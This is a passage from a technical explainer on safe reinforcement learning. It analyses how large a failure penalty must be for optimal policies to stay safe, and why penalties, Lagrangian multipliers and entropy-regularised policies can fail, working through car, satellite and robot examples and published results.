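Massiani and colleagues ask more generally whether a large enough penalty always exists, and whether raising it further harms task performance. They study a penalty $p$ applied once, on entering the failure set. Their main theorem again assumes a maximum delay, $T_f$, between entering an irrecoverable state and failing. Under this assumption, there is a finite $p^*$ such that for every $p > p^*$, all optimal policies of the penalised problem are safe and achieve the highest return possible for a safe policy. They call a value function with this property a *safe value function*.

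The proof compares states outside the feasible region with states inside it. From any state outside, every run fails within $T_f$ steps, which lowers its return by at least $\gamma^{T_f}p$, so a larger penalty can make the values of all these states as low as the designer likes. From any state inside, a safe policy never incurs the penalty, so the value cannot fall below the return of a safe policy. Once the penalty is large enough, even the best state outside is so much worse than the worst state inside that no reward for crossing the boundary can compensate. Raising the penalty further changes only the values of states that an optimal policy never enters from inside the feasible region.

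For discrete time steps, the theorem gives

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward available outside the feasible region. $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for any action that ends outside the region, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for one that ends inside it. $V_{\min}$ is the best safe policy's lowest value in the region. For the car, $T_f$ is 2, $R_{\text{out}}$ and $R_{\text{leave}}$ are both 3, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ and $V_{\min}$ are both 0. The formula gives (3 × 2.71 + 3/0.9)/0.81, or about 14.2.

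That is 3 more than the bound of Thomas and colleagues, because the formula allows for one more reward of 3 in the failed state. In other problems the formula can give the smaller value, because it uses the highest reward outside the feasible region, which may be small even when rewards inside are large.

With $\tau = -1/\ln\gamma$, the factor in front of the brackets is $e^{T_f/\tau}$. The time $\tau$ measures how far ahead the agent effectively looks. For $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about 9.5 steps, so each extra 9.5 steps of delay multiplies the factor by $e$, about 2.7.

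The exponential growth is real and not merely a product of cautious estimates. Massiani and colleagues give an example in continuous time for which their bound is exactly the threshold. A robot drives along a shelf and loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can stay at no cost. If it goes over the near edge instead, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, and then breaks on the ground. When crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time and $\tau$ is 1, the threshold is

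$$p^* = (2 - e^{-5})\,e^{T_f} - 1,$$

where $T_f$ is the duration of the fall. It is about 4.4 for a fall of 1 unit, 295 for a fall of 5 and 44,000 for a fall of 10.

Increasing $\tau$ does not always lower the threshold. If the agent must accept negative rewards to stay safe, a larger $\tau$ makes it count more of them, so failure compares more favorably with staying safe. In the shelf example, the threshold first falls as $\tau$ grows and then rises.

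### Why the delay has to be bounded

The unstable point from the earlier example, which a full push can just hold in place at a distance of 1, violates the theorem's assumption. Suppose the reward is 1 for each step that the point spends beyond that distance and 0 otherwise. Staying safe gives a total reward of 0. A slightly weaker push lets the point move just past a distance of 1, and each step from there gives a reward of 1 for a long time before the point fails at a distance of 10.

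No finite penalty prevents this. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward approaches 10 as failure is delayed longer, while the discounted penalty approaches 0. Even a penalty of one million is too small once failure is 110 steps away, and a controller with fine enough control can delay failure by any number of steps.

Many standard models in control engineering have this feature because small changes in state produce only small changes in motion. Massiani and colleagues concede that their main assumption excludes all such smooth dynamics in continuous time. They argue that the models, rather than the assumption, are usually wrong about the longest delays before failure, since real machines do not stay on the edge of failure indefinitely. A computer model with finitely many states always satisfies the assumption, although its longest delay may depend on how finely the designer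 divides the state space.

### How the task reward moves the threshold

The penalty needed for the same machine can be almost zero or very large, depending on what the designer rewards. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simplified satellite, whose state is its distance from a planet and its speed towards or away from the planet. A weak thruster pushes the satellite inwards or outwards. The satellite fails if it crashes into the planet or drifts out of radio range. They divided the states into a 401 by 301 grid and computed the optimal values for three reward functions, with a discount factor of 0.6.

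The first reward function is 1 when the satellite rests at its target distance and 0 everywhere else. Any penalty above zero is then enough to keep the best policy safe, because the satellite can reach the target from every feasible state and receives no reward on the way to a failure.

The second version gives a reward of 1 whenever the satellite is within one unit of the target distance, whatever its speed. A designer might choose it because it gives the agent more guidance. But it also rewards a satellite that passes through the target zone too fast to recover, and the penalty has to be 111 before the value function is safe everywhere.

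The third function subtracts 1 for high speed and a further amount for using the thruster. The satellite may have to incur both deductions to avoid failure, which makes staying in the feasible region less rewarding, so the penalty has to be 136.

The paper uses these results to advise designers. Positive rewards inside the feasible region and negative rewards outside it never raise the required penalty, but positive rewards outside or negative rewards inside can. This advice is hard to apply because designers rarely know where the region's boundary lies, although they may know some states that are clearly on one side of it.

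In exact arithmetic, any penalty above the threshold leaves the optimal safe policy unchanged, so a designer could choose an enormous one without knowing the threshold. But Massiani and colleagues point out that in a numerical method, a very large penalty can discourage exploration and make the computation unstable. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

### One penalty for every task

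The car's threshold applies to one reward function. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines a *Minmax penalty* that depends on the environment instead. It is the smallest penalty on unsafe states that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. Because outcomes can be random, a safe policy here is one that minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

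Two properties of the environment provide a bound. The *diameter* $D$ is the longest time that a run can be expected to take before it ends. The *controllability*, written $\kappa$ here, measures how much the agent's choices affect the probability of ending in an unsafe state. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, taking a risk can gain the agent at most $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})D$ in other rewards. If the risk adds at least $\kappa$ to the probability of failure, the expected penalty rises by at least $\kappa$ times its size. A penalty is therefore large enough if it exceeds

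$$\frac{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,D}{\kappa}.$$

The argument holds only if $\kappa$ is the *smallest* difference in failure probability between the safest policy and any less safe one. Suppose a single decision has three options. The first is safe and earns 0. The second fails one time in a hundred and otherwise earns 1. The third always fails. With $D=1$ and the largest difference in failure probability, 1, the formula gives a penalty of 1. But the second option is then worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the agent prefers it to the first. The first option is best only if the penalty is above 99. With the smallest difference, 0.01, the formula gives a penalty of 100, which is enough.

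The smallest difference must be calculated over deterministic policies only. If policies may choose at random, one can take the risky option once in a million decisions and another once in a billion, so the difference can be arbitrarily small and the formula gives no finite penalty. Leaving out random policies loses nothing for the penalised problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

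Any penalty larger than the formula's value is safe, but a smaller one is not always unsafe. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe option that earns 1 and one that certainly fails. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives a penalty of 1, but the safe option is also best with a penalty of 0.5, or with no penalty at all. A smaller penalty is unsafe only in tasks whose rewards make the risky option better despite the penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore place the Minmax penalty between a lower and an upper bound, and they state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected.

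The analysis also covers only failures that end the run, so it does not apply to a robot that strays onto forbidden grass and carries on. It requires every run to end eventually, so it does not apply directly to the example of the car in front of the wall, which has no finite diameter because the car can stay parked forever.

A later version, in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), replaces the formula with a rule of thumb. The agent records the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as its penalty. The rule works with any standard algorithm and adds no settings to tune. For the car, restricted to distances of up to 10, the highest safe value is 8.05 and the lowest is 0, so the first penalty would be about 8, well above the threshold.

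However, the rule may keep raising the penalty after this point. At (1, 2) a crash is certain, so the penalty lowers the estimated value of that state to well below zero. This widens the difference between the highest and lowest values, which increases the penalty again. Taken literally, the rule would raise the penalty for as long as the agent kept updating its estimates for irrecoverable states. That would not make the optimal policy unsafe, but it could bring back the numerical problems of very large penalties.

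### From the bound to a learning algorithm

All these thresholds concern optimal policies, which an agent that is still learning does not yet have. Thomas and colleagues used their bound to build *Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization* (SMBPO), an algorithm that lets the agent experience most of its failures in a learned model instead of the real environment.

The algorithm trains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward. It uses these networks to simulate 10-step continuations from states the agent has visited in real runs, and adds them to the training data. A simulated run that enters the failure set receives the penalty, as a real one would. After each real run, the algorithm recomputes $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. The discount factor is 0.99, so a delay of 10 steps multiplies the range of rewards by only 1.106. With the car's rewards, $C$ would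 be 0.32 per step.

The paper also proves a guarantee for an agent whose model is imperfect. The model must predict a set of possible next states, and this set must always contain the true one. The paper calls such a model *calibrated*. The agent then computes its action values with a pessimistic form of the Bellman equation, the *Bellmin operator*:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

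Here $\hat T(s,a)$ is the predicted set and $\tilde r$ is the reward with the penalty included. Taking the minimum evaluates each action as if the worst predicted state will occur, so the resulting pessimistic values are never higher than the true ones. If at least one action has a pessimistic value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe.

Suppose that, under the car's model, a moving car may cover either as many cells as its speed or one more, while a parked car stays put. Let $C$ be 1.2, just above the bound. Accelerating at (7, 2) might take the car to (4, 3) or to (3, 3). A crash is unavoidable from (3, 3), so the pessimistic value of accelerating is about −4. Holding the speed takes the car at worst to (4, 2), from which it can still stop, so that action has a positive value. The car therefore holds its speed, which is safe, but with an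 accurate model it could have accelerated and earned more.

The guarantee does not cover the algorithm used in the experiments, because the predictions of a few neural networks may not include the true next state. The implementation also uses the average over the models instead of the minimum, because the minimum made the agent so cautious that it explored too little.

### What happened in simulation

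Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each earned reward for moving forward. The cheetah failed if its head touched the ground, and the others failed, in effect, by falling over. Any failure ended the episode. They compared SMBPO with four model-free safety methods and with MBPO, the model-based algorithm it builds on, and averaged the results over five runs of each method.

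SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of the model-free safety methods with a fraction of their violations. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, since SMBPO also had a learned model. MBPO is a more informative comparison because it is the same algorithm with $C$ set to zero. It learned about as quickly but had more violations, so the penalty itself reduced violations, although SMBPO's agents still fell over during training.

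When $C$ was set by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the agents took longer to earn high returns. This is consistent with the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, in which the optimal policy stays the same for any penalty above the threshold. A larger penalty still changes how the agent learns that policy, because an agent penalised more for falling tries fewer new movements.

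The Minmax approach has also had some success with neural networks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues added a learned penalty to TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and obtained safer policies than their baselines in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. The baselines included two methods that constrain expected cost, both with a budget of zero. In a task where each collision ended the run, these two methods still collided relatively often, while the penalised agent collided much less but also earned a lower return. Nangue Tasse and colleagues remark that researchers usually test constrained methods with generous budgets, such as a total cost of 25. Testing with a budget of zero is fair if the aim is to avoid failure altogether, but it shows little about how such methods perform with the budgets their developers tuned them for.

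### Penalising the mistake instead of the crash

The exponential factor arises because the penalty comes long after the mistake. Massiani and colleagues therefore suggest penalising the earlier state when one bad state inevitably leads to another.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, apply this idea to robots that get stuck during training, for example after pushing an object off a table. Their method, PAINT, replaces the reward with $r_{\min}-\varepsilon$ from the first irreversible state onwards, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. An action that leads there is then worth

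$$\frac{r_{\min}-\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

which is less than the $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ that an agent earns at the very least by staying among reversible states. The delay no longer appears in the comparison, so any positive $\varepsilon$ is enough. If the designer of the car charged 0.1 per step from (3, 3) onwards and withheld all other rewards there, accelerating at (6, 2) would be worth −1, against 4.61 for the safe run. The crash itself would need no penalty.

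This works only if "irreversible" is defined to suit the task. Xie and colleagues call a state reversible if the robot can reach it from its starting states and then return to them. This suits a robot arm that practises the same task repeatedly. But the car has no reverse gear, so its first move forward is irreversible by this definition. The designer would have to penalise the irrecoverable states instead, which requires knowing which states those are.

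PAINT gets this knowledge by asking a person about states in a recording of the robot. Once a robot has entered an irreversible state, all later states are irreversible too, so the person only has to find the first one. The method starts by asking about the middle of the recording, and each answer halves the part left to search. A recording of 10,000 steps needs about 14 answers instead of 10,000. A neural network learns from the answers to recognise irreversible states, and the robot uses the network's predictions to set the penalty and to decide when to ask for help. On object-manipulation tasks, the robots needed around 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier algorithms.

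The network's mistakes can undo the benefit of penalising early. If it calls an irrecoverable state harmless, the penalty there disappears, and if it calls a harmless state irreversible, the agent avoids it for no reason. Xie and colleagues prove that if the network's estimate is wrong by at most $\delta$ in every state, the resulting policy loses at most

$$\frac{2\,\delta\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min}+\varepsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

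compared with the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 already allows a loss of 200, twice the highest return that any policy could earn. The bound therefore promises something only if the network is almost perfect in every state, including those that the robot has never visited.

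## When does a penalty, fixed or tuned, stop guaranteeing safety?

Any one-off penalty above about 3.6 keeps the car safe, but only if the designer tolerates no crashes, the road is dry, the car always takes the action with the highest value, and its estimates of those values are exact. Practical systems often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Many algorithms also adjust the penalty during training, so the designer doesn't have to choose its size, but this creates new difficulties.

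### When the designer allows some risk

If a large penalty eliminates failure, a smaller one might be expected to permit a little of it. Massiani and colleagues give a two-state example in which no penalty does this. An agent can stay in a safe state and earn nothing, or leave, which earns 1 but leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1. The reward for leaving counts as 0.1, and the failure penalty $p$, which arrives one step later, counts as $0.01p$. An agent that leaves with probability $\theta$ therefore has an average return of

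$$\theta\,(0.1 - 0.01\,p).$$

The best policy always leaves if $p$ is below 10 and never leaves if $p$ is above 10. At exactly 10, the return is zero for every $\theta$, so a policy that always fails scores as well as one that never does.

Suppose the designer limits the expected discounted cost of failure to 0.01. Failure happens one step after the decision, so if the agent decides only once, a policy that leaves with probability $\theta$ has an expected discounted cost of $0.1\theta$. The best permitted policy therefore leaves with probability 0.1. (If the agent chooses again at every step, the limit allows a probability of 1/11.) No penalty makes this policy the only optimal one, because a penalty of 10 makes every policy optimal and any other penalty makes this one suboptimal.

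The car has the same problem. From (4, 3), the best safe run and the best run that crashes are equally good at a penalty of about 3.457. With a lower penalty, the optimal policy always crashes from there, and with a higher one it never does, so a designer who would accept one crash in a hundred cannot get that rate by choosing a penalty.

### Why a zero duality gap does not prevent this

A theorem about constrained problems may seem to contradict the example. It concerns the *Lagrangian*, which combines the return $V_r$ and the cost $V_c$ using a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

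$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi - \xi).$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, maximising $L$ is an ordinary penalised problem. The maximum is an upper bound on the best return within the limit $\xi$, because the subtracted term is zero or negative for any policy that respects the limit. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest such bound over all multipliers and that best return.

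In the two-state example, the return and the cost are both $0.1\theta$ and the limit is 0.01.

| Multiplier | Best probability of leaving | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.055 |
| 1 | any | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.020 |

The lowest bound is 0.01, which equals the return of the best permitted policy, so the gap is zero. The bound reaches this value at a multiplier of 1, which corresponds to the penalty of 10 because that penalty arrives one step after the cost.

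Paternain and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the gap is zero for a general class of policies, and approximately zero for policies with a rich enough parametrisation. A zero gap means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. It guarantees that one of the policies that maximise $L$ at the right multiplier is the policy the designer wants. An algorithm may return a different maximiser, which in the example could be a policy that always fails. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) spells out what the theorem seems to imply, that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one once the right multiplier is known, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Paternain and colleagues warn that a zero gap does not mean the problem can always be solved.

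The duality gap may be positive if the designer knows the transition probabilities only within a range and judges each policy by its worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

A limit of zero avoids ties. The agent then has to stay in the feasible region, and choosing the best safe actions there is an ordinary Markov decision process, which has a deterministic optimal policy. Any penalty above the threshold makes every unsafe action strictly worse than the best safe one. Massiani and colleagues point out that their threshold theorem is in this sense stronger than a zero duality gap.

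### When outcomes are random

On an icy road even a careful driver may crash, so a penalty has to separate dangerous actions from less dangerous ones. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to this case. The designer chooses a tolerance $\beta$. An action is acceptable if, with the safest driving afterwards, the probability of ever failing is below $\beta$. After any other action, the probability of failing within $H$ steps must be at least $q$, whatever the agent does next. The penalty $C$, paid at every step after failure, must then satisfy

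$$C > \frac{r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H) - (1-\beta)\,r_{\min}}{q\gamma^H-\beta},$$

together with a second condition that is much weaker in the example below. The formula makes sense only if $q\gamma^H > \beta$.

That requirement comes from comparing two worst cases. The proof assumes that an acceptable action fails immediately with probability $\beta$, and that an unacceptable one fails with probability $q$, but only after $H$ steps. A larger penalty lowers the value of both actions, so it favours the acceptable one only if the discounted risk of the unacceptable one is greater than the tolerated risk $\beta$.

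On the icy road, braking has no effect one time in ten. After any unacceptable action, the car crashes within four steps with probability at least 0.1. Since 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.0656 is above the tolerance of 0.05, the bound applies and gives a penalty of about 180 per step, compared with 1.1 on a dry road.

Other tolerances give no bound. At a tolerance of 0.07, the requirement fails because 0.0656 is too small. At 0.03, actions that take the car to (7, 3) become unacceptable because the risk from there is 0.037. The value of $q$ then cannot exceed 0.037, and the discounted risk is at most 0.024.

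The condition given by Thomas and colleagues can hold if there is a gap in the risks, with no action's risk between $\beta$ and $\beta/\gamma^H$. On the icy road, no action has a risk between 0.037 and 0.1. Where risk rises smoothly with speed, there is no such gap, so the bound does not apply. Thomas and colleagues remark that $q$ can never exceed the tolerance, which would make their condition impossible to satisfy, but this is true only if some action has a risk exactly equal to the tolerance.

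Even when the guarantee applies, it covers single actions, not whole runs. Suppose an agent can stop safely at any time or take a gamble that fails with probability 0.04. At a tolerance of 0.05, each gamble is acceptable because the agent could stop afterwards, but an agent that keeps gambling will almost certainly fail eventually.

Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to carry over if there are states from which the agent can avoid failure no matter what disturbances occur. On the icy road, only a parked car is in such a state. If no such states exist, they expect penalties to make the resulting policy worse and recommend a limit on risk instead.

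### When the policy chooses at random

Some widely used algorithms, including soft actor-critic, reward an agent for keeping its choices random, which helps it explore. They add the policy's *entropy*, a measure of its randomness, to the reward at every step, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ called the temperature. The entropy is 0 if the agent always picks the same action and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ if it picks among three actions with equal probability. The optimal policy then has the form

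$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}}.$$

Every action has a positive probability under this formula, however low its value. No finite penalty can therefore make the policy strictly safe.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee for deterministic systems. For any $\delta > 0$, there is a finite penalty above which the optimal policy gives each unsafe action in the feasible region a probability of at most $\delta$. A large enough penalty also brings the probabilities of safe actions as close as desired to those of the best policy that never takes an unsafe action. The proof extends that of the earlier theorem. By the formula, an unsafe action becomes ten times less likely when its value falls by about $2.3\alpha$. If failure is three steps away and $\gamma$ is 0.9, this requires raising the penalty by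 about $3.2\alpha$.

The limit $\delta$ applies at every step, so the risk adds up over a run. If the agent takes an unsafe action with probability 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, it has a 63% chance of taking at least one.

An engineer can avoid this risk by training the random policy and then deploying its *mode*, which always takes the most probable action. With three actions, the most probable one has probability at least one third. If $\delta$ is below one third, that action cannot be unsafe, so the mode is strictly safe.

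The penalty has to grow with the temperature to keep guaranteeing safety. In one of the paper's test problems, an agent that falls off a cliff stays at the bottom but can still choose among four actions that do nothing. It therefore keeps collecting the maximum entropy, worth about $28\alpha$ in total with a discount factor of 0.95. For any fixed penalty, the agent gives up safety for entropy when the temperature is high enough.

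With a sufficient penalty, however, a higher temperature can make the mode more robust, because the agent tends to keep its distance from the edge of the feasible region. Few actions are safe near the edge, so the agent cannot be both safe and random there. At (4, 3), for example, braking is the only safe action, so a safe policy has no entropy in that state, while at (7, 2) all three actions are safe.

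Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues tested this on a pendulum and the hopper. The pendulum failed if it tilted more than 90°, and its reward drew it towards 40°, where its motor could not hold it. They trained 25 agents at each temperature without noise, then ran the modes with random noise added to every action. The table gives the share of runs without failure for noise of up to half the largest action.

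| Temperature | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, noise | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The extra robustness reduced the return. The pendulum stayed closer to upright, and some hoppers learned to stand still. At a temperature of 1.0 the hopper also failed in 11% of runs without any noise, although the theory says that a sufficient penalty makes the mode safe. The penalty may have been too small, or training may not have found the optimal policy. The paper attributes the large differences between training runs to suboptimal solutions. (It gives the hopper's penalty as 500 in the text and 300 in the table of settings.)

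### When a neural network estimates the values

The threshold theorems rely on the penalty lowering the values of irrecoverable states without affecting those of feasible ones. A neural network computes all values from the same parameters, so changing one state's estimate also changes the estimates for similar states. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis does not hold in this case, and they leave open whether any finite penalty is then enough.

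Suppose a network's estimate for the feasible state (4, 3) mixes in 1% of the value of the irrecoverable state (3, 3). With a penalty of 10, the value of (3, 3) is −3.4, and the estimate for (4, 3) falls only from 2.90 to 2.84. With a penalty of 1,000, the value of (3, 3) is about −805, and the estimate for (4, 3) drops to −5.2. The car would then stop early to avoid (4, 3), even though that state is safe.

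A large penalty can slow learning even without a neural network. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 on an agent that walked across a grid to a goal next to lava. The agent kept a separate value for every state and action, and a random move replaced one in four of its moves. It took longer to settle on a policy with larger penalties, but small ones left it with a policy that often ended in the lava. With the paper's learning rate of 0.1, one accidental step into the lava at a penalty of 5 lowers an initial estimate of zero to −0.5, which is half the size of the reward for reaching the goal. The agent needs further visits to correct that estimate.

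### Penalties that tune themselves

Lagrangian methods let the algorithm find the size of the penalty. The agent maximises its reward minus a multiplier times the cost, and the algorithm regularly updates the multiplier by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - \xi)\big),$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the measured cost, $\xi$ the limit and $\eta$ a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

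Suppose the car starts every run at (4, 3), the limit is one crash in a hundred runs, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The multiplier is the one-off penalty and starts at 0, and the car switches to the best policy after each update. At first the car always crashes, so the multiplier rises by 0.099 per update and passes 3.457 after 35 updates. The car then stops crashing, and the multiplier falls by 0.001 per update until it drops below 3.457 again. From then on, the car alternates between one update with a policy that always crashes and 99 updates with a policy that never crashes.

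Over a long training run, the average crash rate approaches the 1% the designer specified. But each policy along the way crashes either always or never, so an engineer who stops training at the wrong moment will deploy one that always crashes. Tuning the multiplier finds the right penalty, but at that penalty the two kinds of policy still score equally.

With a cost limit of zero, the multiplier can never fall, because the measured cost is never negative. It rises with every failure until failures stop and then stays constant, so the algorithm ends up with a fixed penalty that it found by failing. In this example, the car would follow 35 crashing policies before the multiplier was large enough.

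*Reward constrained policy optimization* (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced in 2018, combines a multiplier with a safety critic, a learned estimate of future failure. Thomas and colleagues describe it as optimising a reward penalised according to this critic. If the critic is accurate, the penalty comes when the agent makes the mistake instead of when it crashes, so the penalty need not grow exponentially with the delay between the two. The agent gets no early warning of any danger the critic misses.

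Self-tuning methods still have settings that someone must choose. For their comparisons, Thomas and colleagues tried safety weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for each Lagrangian method. They chose 1,000 for the basic method on the hopper and half-cheetah, and 1 on the ant and humanoid. In *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024) similarly warn that constrained methods may converge to a poor policy if the safety limit is badly tuned.

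Their alternative has no such limit. It multiplies a positive reward by $1-\lambda Q_{\text{safe}}$, where $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety critic's estimate of risk, so an action earns less the riskier it looks. It multiplies a negative reward by $\lambda Q_{\text{safe}}$, which removes the negative reward where the critic predicts no risk. An agent penalized for using fuel, for example, then has no reason to save it while the critic predicts no risk, so the method can change the task as well as the level of safety.

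### Why the multiplier oscillates

The car in the example above responded to each new multiplier immediately. A real agent takes many updates to change its behaviour, and this delay makes the swings larger. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if it is already high enough and the agent only needs time to adapt. By the time the cost falls to the limit, the multiplier is too high and the agent becomes overcautious. The multiplier then falls while the cost stays below the limit, and ends up too low.

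A simplified model shows why the swings need not die out. Let $e$ be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and suppose that $e$ falls at a rate proportional to how far $\lambda$ is above the right value $\lambda^*$. Then

$$\dot e = -k(\lambda-\lambda^*), \qquad \dot\lambda = \eta e, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \ddot e = -k\eta\,e .$$

The last equation also describes a weight on a frictionless spring, which swings back and forth forever. The cost oscillates in the same way and is above the limit for half of each cycle.

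Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the standard update as *integral control*, in which a controller responds to the sum of all past errors. They added the other two terms of a PID controller, a standard device in engineering:

$$\lambda_t = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_{i\le t} e_i + K_D\,(e_t-e_{t-1})\Big).$$

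The proportional term, with weight $K_P$, responds to the current violation and disappears when the violation does. In the spring model it acts as friction, so the swings die out. The derivative term, with weight $K_D$, raises the multiplier when the cost is rising quickly, even before the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on the Safety Gym navigation tasks, which OpenAI released in 2019.

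### Constraining the update instead of the reward

*Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, does not add a penalty to the reward. At each update, it estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the reward and the cost, then makes the change that most improves the reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. It allows only small changes, for which the estimates are fairly accurate.

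Sometimes no small change satisfies the limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) notes that the designer must then add a separate recovery rule, and that both this rule and the approximation errors harm performance. It reports that Lagrangian methods are simpler and do better on some complex tasks.

Later papers give conflicting accounts of how CPO performed on Safety Gym. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods satisfied the constraints and outperformed CPO. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that CPO had a lower total cost than the Lagrangian version of TRPO in the 2019 results, and they found the same order in their own modified task. CPO's ranking may depend on the task and the constraint limit, so these results do not show that one approach is generally safer.

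*Saute RL* (2022) compared several methods during training on Car Goal, a simulated driving task. Its table gives the average safety cost per run and the costs that 90% and 99% of runs did not exceed.

| Method | Task score | Average cost | 90% of runs | 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
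| PID multiplier | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID multiplier reduced the average cost by almost a third compared with no safety method, but its worst runs were worse, which is possible because the constraint applies only to the average. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between the PID and ordinary multipliers even after considerable tuning, and none of the Lagrangian methods converged on another task, Reacher.

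Sauté, the paper's method, adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so the agent can respond as the budget runs out. At least 99% of its runs had no cost, but the average across all runs was 0.22, so the runs that did have a cost averaged 22 or more. Because the paper was comparing its own method with rivals, independent results would be stronger evidence.

### One multiplier for each state

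A single multiplier enforces a limit on the crash rate averaged over all starting states. Suppose one run in fifty starts at (3, 3), where a crash is certain. The crash rate is then at least 0.02, so no policy can meet a limit of 0.01, and the multiplier rises forever even if the car never crashes from any other starting state. A limit of 0.03 can be met, but it also allows the agent to crash in another 1% of runs where it could have avoided crashing.

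Ma and colleagues give each starting state its own limit and its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$, which a neural network computes. A state's multiplier rises while the expected discounted cost from that state is above the limit $d$ and falls while that cost is below it. The constraint applies only to feasible states, here meaning those from which some policy keeps the cost within $d$.

At (3, 3), even the best driver crashes after two steps, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the cost is 0.81. If the limit $d$ is 0.01, the cost exceeds it by at least 0.8 at every update, and the multiplier grows without bound. At (4, 3), the multiplier grows only until braking becomes the better choice. A multiplier that never stops growing therefore indicates a state from which no policy can meet the limit.

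Ma and colleagues also interpret small multipliers, taking zero to indicate a state inside the feasible region and a finite positive value to indicate a state on its edge. This can work because of discounting. If every state that can follow $s$ has a cost of at most $d$, then $s$ has a cost of at most $0.9d$ and does not reach the limit. A state can reach the limit only if the policy may step from it to a state outside the feasible region.

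In practice, the multipliers are a less reliable guide to which states are feasible. Training stops after finitely many updates, so the designer must pick a cut-off above which a multiplier counts as infinite. A low cut-off could label a feasible state infeasible, because such a state may need a very large multiplier if failure is slow. If the agent rarely visits an infeasible state, that state's multiplier may still be below the cut-off when training stops. The interpretation of finite multipliers also assumes a zero duality gap for the state-by-state problem.

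Whether a state is infeasible also depends on the limit. Because the cost is discounted, a state counts as feasible if the agent can delay an inevitable crash for long enough.

Ma and colleagues report fewer violations and higher rewards than earlier methods in their experiments. They also present a theorem that, under convexity assumptions, the best policy with state-by-state limits earns at least as much as the best policy with one average limit. Another of their theorems implies that it cannot earn more. If all starting states are feasible, any policy that meets the limit from each of them also meets it on average, so the average limit allows every policy that the state-by-state limits allow. The higher rewards in the experiments must therefore come from better learning, not a better optimum.

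## How does reachability analysis find the states from which failure can be avoided?

If a state's multiplier never stops growing, that suggests failure can't be avoided from that state, but the pattern appears only after long training. Reachability analysis computes the feasible region directly from the failure set and a model of how the system moves, without using the task reward. It gives each state a number whose sign shows whether the system can still avoid failure.

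### The smallest margin along a run

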